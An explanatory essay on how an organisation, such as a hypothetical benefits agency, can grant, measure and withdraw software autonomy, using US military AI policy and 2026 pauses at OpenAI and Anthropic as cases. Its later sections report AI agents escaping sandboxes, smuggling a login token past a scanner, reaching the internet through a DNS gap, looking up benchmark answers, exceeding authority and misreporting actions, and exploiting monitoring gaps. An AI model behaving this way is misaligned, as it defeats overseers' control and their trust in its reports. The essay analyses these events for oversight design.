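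The case for reserving a decision for people is much stronger where nobody can measure the machine's accuracy. There is no record of real nuclear attacks on which to test a system that recommends a response, so no evidence supports a claim that it would decide better than a president. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, not a treaty, and included no means of checking whether either side keeps to it. They also did not specify what control requires. A president with six minutes and a summary written by AI would technically make the decision, but would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

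US policy on other weapons leaves more to commanders. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require someone to approve each strike, though people often read it that way, and it bans no class of autonomous weapon, as officials who worked on the 2023 text explain in War on the Rocks. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

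The directive is meant to make that judgement an informed one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators must be trained in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily. Those requirements address some of what went wrong with Patriot, but they don't cover a minimum time to decide or a second source of information.

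In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*, 2026), so the 2023 wording may be out of date. The memorandum also calls for faster military use of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). In early December, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

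The military's targeting doctrine may be moving people from in the loop to on the loop. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. But the Patriot case is a reason to be suspicious of the argument from speed. Speed may be a reason to automate missile defence, but human monitoring is also least likely to work when events move fast.

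Others have tried to set firmer limits. AP reports that Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The dispute ended up in court. A Senate panel has approved rules that would spell out what human judgment requires, including supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected its targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These requirements are easier to check than the word "appropriate", although a system could meet all of them and still give the operator only a minute to decide.

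The benefits agency can reserve a decision for an official and still use the software. For the 1,000 decisions a year that could cause a family to lose its home, a caseworker could spend 30 minutes deciding before seeing the software's proposal, and a second caseworker could examine any disagreement. An official would remain answerable, and the comparison would expose many of the mistakes that the caseworker or the software would make alone. This would take 30,000 minutes a year, not counting the second caseworker's time. The random sample would take another 30,000, leaving 240,000 minutes for 15-minute reviews of the 16,000 riskiest of the other claims.

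## Granting, widening and withdrawing autonomy

Under this division of time, the benefits agency's software would decide about 81,000 claims a year without a person reviewing them first. If the agency granted that authority all at once, it would learn about the software's mistakes from the people harmed by them. It can instead extend the authority one type of claim at a time and write down beforehand what would lead it to withdraw that authority.

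### Four stages

The process starts with *shadow running*, in which the software decides real claims but its decisions have no effect. A caseworker decides the same claims from the original documents without seeing the software's answers, and a second caseworker settles any disagreement. Many disagreements will turn out to come from caseworkers' mistakes. The comparison can't reveal an error that the software and the first caseworker both make, such as overlooking a missing page.

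| Stage | What the software may do | What people do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record decisions that have no effect | Decide a random sample from the original documents, and review other claims as before | No harmful error in about 3,000 checked claims |
| Reversible decisions | Approve simple claims | Decide all refusals, and check a random sample of approvals | Errors in the sample stay within the limit for several months |
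| More types of claim | Approve harder claims, and end payments after two weeks' notice | Review the riskiest claims, and check a random sample of the rest | A new set of checked claims for each type |
| Limit of authority | Make no decision that could cost a family its home | Make those 1,000 decisions a year | None, because the agency reserves them |

An approval is reversible only if the agency promises not to reclaim money it paid by mistake. Otherwise a claimant may face a demand for repayment two years later, as Robodebt's victims did.

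AI developers follow a similar order with new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a process that starts with research in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments), moves to closely monitored use inside the company, and ends with release to customers.

Before each step, the agency should write down why it believes the step is safe. Engineers call this a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because evidence about people with one employer does not justify letting the software decide claims from the self-employed. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions, which staff can then monitor.

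### What 3,000 clean decisions show

The agency needs an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 before it can do without review. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harmful error in *n* independent decisions is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*n* × *p*)

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *n* × *p* must equal 3 at that point, which gives:

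95% upper bound on the error rate = 3 ÷ *n*

A test of 3,000 decisions without an error supports an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Software that only just meets that requirement will usually fail the test.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 3,000 decisions | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

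If the checkers find one error, the agency needs about 4,700 decisions to support the same rate, and if they find two, it needs about 6,300. It has to choose the sample size in advance and count every error, because an agency that restarts the count after each error will eventually get a clean run of 3,000 by luck. If the checkers find only 85% of harmful errors, the agency needs about 3,500 clean decisions instead of 3,000.

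At 12 minutes each, 3,000 checks take 600 hours. The agency could do 40 a day for 15 weeks, which would take eight of its 20 daily hours. Its current software would probably fail in the first week, so the agency cannot grant any authority until the supplier improves it.

Checking enough decisions becomes impractical for the worst harms. To keep wrongful evictions to five a year without review, the agency would need an error rate of 1 in 20,000, and showing that would take 60,000 decisions without an error. Checking those would take 12,000 hours, more than two years of the agency's entire review time.

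### When a clean record misleads

The 3/*n* rule assumes that errors are independent and that future claims will resemble those in the test. A fault that ruins a whole day's claims breaks the first assumption. For that kind of fault, the 15-week test provides only 75 observations, one per working day. The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 75, or one day in 25, so a clean test could not rule out ten such days a year.

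Claims also change. A new law may alter the rent rules, a large employer may redesign its payslips, or fraudsters may discover what the software accepts. The clean record then comes from claims unlike those the agency now receives, so the affected types of claim should go back to shadow running.

A new model version is a harder problem, because the evidence applies only to the version that was tested. If the supplier releases an update every three months, a 15-week test will never finish before the next one. The agency can refuse some updates. It can also run each new version on the 3,000 old claims and get results within minutes, because it already knows the correct answers. If the supplier hasn't trained the software on those claims, this will reveal new mistakes on familiar claims, but it won't reveal mistakes on new kinds of claims.

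Some AI systems can recognise a test and change what they do. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training had to identify a person from clues about a blog post, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, and searched the test's questions for the answer. Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that reached the real internet after the company had told them they were in a simulation. The models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing nothing was real.

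Shadow running reduces this problem for the benefits software, because the claims are real and nothing in them shows whether the decision will take effect. It works less well for an agent that can see the results of its actions, because the agent may notice that a payment it sent never arrived.

### Authority that grows without a decision

The four stages are useless if the software gains authority without anybody deciding to grant it. An article in Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication, describes how this happens in recruitment. A tool begins by summarising CVs and later ranks them. Recruiters have too many CVs to read, so somebody sets a cut-off so that they see only the top quarter. Eventually the tool automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off. Each change saves time, and nobody approves the tool's move from giving advice to making decisions.

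In the article's example, 600 people apply for a job and the software removes 450 of them. A manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and chooses one. The manager makes the final decision after the software has already made most of the rejections. The article cites a 2022 survey in which 64% of human resources professionals said their automated tools filtered out unqualified applicants, but the survey is old and its data are self-reported. The article also describes the framework behind it as unvalidated, though the framework gives an assessor a sequence to look for.

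| Change at the benefits agency | What an assessor would find |
|---|---|
| The software summarises documents | Caseworkers open fewer originals |
| It ranks claims by risk | Low-ranked claims get shorter reviews |
| A cut-off hides low-ranked claims | More claims take effect without anyone opening them |
| The software refuses some claims automatically | Refusal letters go out before anyone has read the file |

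The agency can detect all but the first two changes by tracking the share of refusals that took effect before a person opened the evidence. Each month, it should compare this share with the share it authorised, because a comparison with the previous month will miss a slow increase. If a team leader facing a backlog moves the cut-off so that caseworkers see the riskiest 12,000 claims a year instead of 16,000, that removes 4,000 claims from review. Changing the cut-off should therefore require the same approval as a new model version. The agency should also ask its supplier whether the software ranks or rejects by default, and whether it logs every change to its settings.

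Software can enforce some limits on agents' autonomy. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that a written specification define what an application's agents may do, where they must stop for a person, and how their permissions may change. Separate software would enforce these limits, so they wouldn't depend on the agents' restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected parts but report no evidence from ordinary use. Their design could stop an agent from widening its own authority, but a busy manager with permission to edit the specification could still widen it.

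### Triggers that narrow authority

The agency should choose its triggers for withdrawing autonomy before the software acts alone, when nobody has a backlog to clear or a successful project to defend. Each trigger needs an immediate consequence and a condition for restoring autonomy.

| Trigger | Immediate change | Condition for restoring authority |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample reveals two harmful errors in three months | Caseworkers decide all refusals | Staff find the cause, and the corrected software passes a new test |
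| The tax authority's records are unavailable | The software holds claims that need them | The records return, and the software completes the missing comparisons |
| The supplier changes the model | The new version returns to shadow running | It passes on old claims and on a new sample |
| The decision log stops working | The software stops deciding | Staff repair the log and check the decisions it missed |

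The number in the top row is a trade-off between detecting a rise in errors quickly and avoiding false alarms. The agency's random sample covers eight unreviewed claims a day. If the error rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the sample would take on average 25 working days to reveal two errors, and the software would make about 80 harmful errors in that time. Waiting for a third error would take about 37 days and allow about 120 harmful errors, more than the agency tolerates in a year. With a trigger of two, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every three years, which the agency can accept if the response takes little effort.

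OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for pausing activity in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is a good rule because staff don't have to prove the danger is real before stopping the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause can also happen automatically and that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

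A written trigger can still fail. When an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reports. The agency should rehearse its triggers, including the automatic ones, and name the person who acts if they fail.

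### Who does the work when the software stops

Claims keep arriving after the agency withdraws the software's authority. The caseworkers have 20 hours a day. The four reserved decisions take two of those hours, and the remaining 18 are enough for 90 ordinary claims, which leaves another 306 waiting each day. After ten working days, more than 3,000 people would be waiting for a decision.

The agency has to decide in advance whose claims will wait if the software is stopped. It could continue existing payments, put urgent rent claims first, and make provisional payments to people whose claims look straightforward. Without such a plan, managers would be under pressure to ignore the trigger, because stopping the software would cause immediate and visible hardship while its errors may stay hidden.

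Narrowing the software's authority is often better than removing it. Caseworkers could decide the claims it would usually refuse, about 40 a day, in eight hours. The software would still approve the rest, so no backlog would form. This protects claimants if the fault causes wrongful refusals, but not if it makes approved payments too small, so the restriction has to match the fault.

All these figures depend on caseworkers still being able to decide a claim by hand in 12 minutes. Some may have lost the skill by then, and newer staff may never have learned it. The random sample and the reserved decisions give caseworkers some practice, so the agency should rotate both tasks among them. It should also run a few days a year without the software and measure how many claims they complete. If the agency had halved its caseworkers' hours to save money, they could decide 44 claims a day instead of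 94, so the cost of autonomy includes paying for spare staff.

AI companies have had to find staff and time for their own pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Meeting the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security, and OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety research into secure environments. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to a security effort that began in April, and its product teams paused most new features. These pauses mainly delayed the companies' own work, but a pause at a benefits agency would delay money that other people need for rent.

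### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The two companies restricted their models for different reasons in the four cases below. All four accounts rely mainly on the companies' own statements, some of them as reported in the press.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | It got round restrictions during limited internal use | Internal access | OpenAI published none beforehand, and relied on new safeguards and a replay test | Limited, monitored access restored before 20 July |
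| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out | Training resumed on 1 October, but not for the model involved |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests | The planned October release | OpenAI announced none | Shelved in late September, with no new date |
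| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Training in those environments for several weeks | New monitoring, with manual review or better monitoring for some | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model in the top row, which can work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the test's public instructions asked for them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two to get it past the scanner.

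OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough. Its new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue. This arrangement is better than having the user approve each step, although a tired user could dismiss the monitor's warnings too.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay is limited evidence, because the model may not try the same thing twice. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. Judging the command by its result seems too lenient, even if the damage would have stayed on one machine.

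The September pause began with a false assumption in a safety case. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to test the connection, then sent 18 more questions. Business Standard reports that the agent did this even though training already penalised it.

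OpenAI then told its own agents to try to break out. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new offline setting with several layers of isolation. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit. The condition for resuming also required further testing without specifying what result would keep training paused.

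OpenAI withheld authority from GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the release as cancelled, and Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date. False reports are especially damaging to the case for autonomy, because if an agent misdescribes what it did, even 3,000 clean reports from it are no evidence that it behaved well.

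In April, before its summer pause, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

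### Outside checks

The companies judged their own evidence in all four cases, and each had a commercial reason to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a sign that a company could give itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that nothing ensures OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. Published goals don't ensure it either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's safety roadmap describes its goals as "no hard commitments".

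METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports.

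Those figures weaken OpenAI's statement of 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring the long-running model. OpenAI would have missed any circumvention in activity it did not monitor, although it may have monitored that model more fully than average. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

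Their review ended before the September pause, so it did not cover the decision to resume. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the summary released to the public. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it predates all four cases. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

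The benefits agency can arrange a stronger check at little cost by having an outside auditor choose the 3,000 claims, decide some of them again from the original documents, and publish the result whether or not the software passes.
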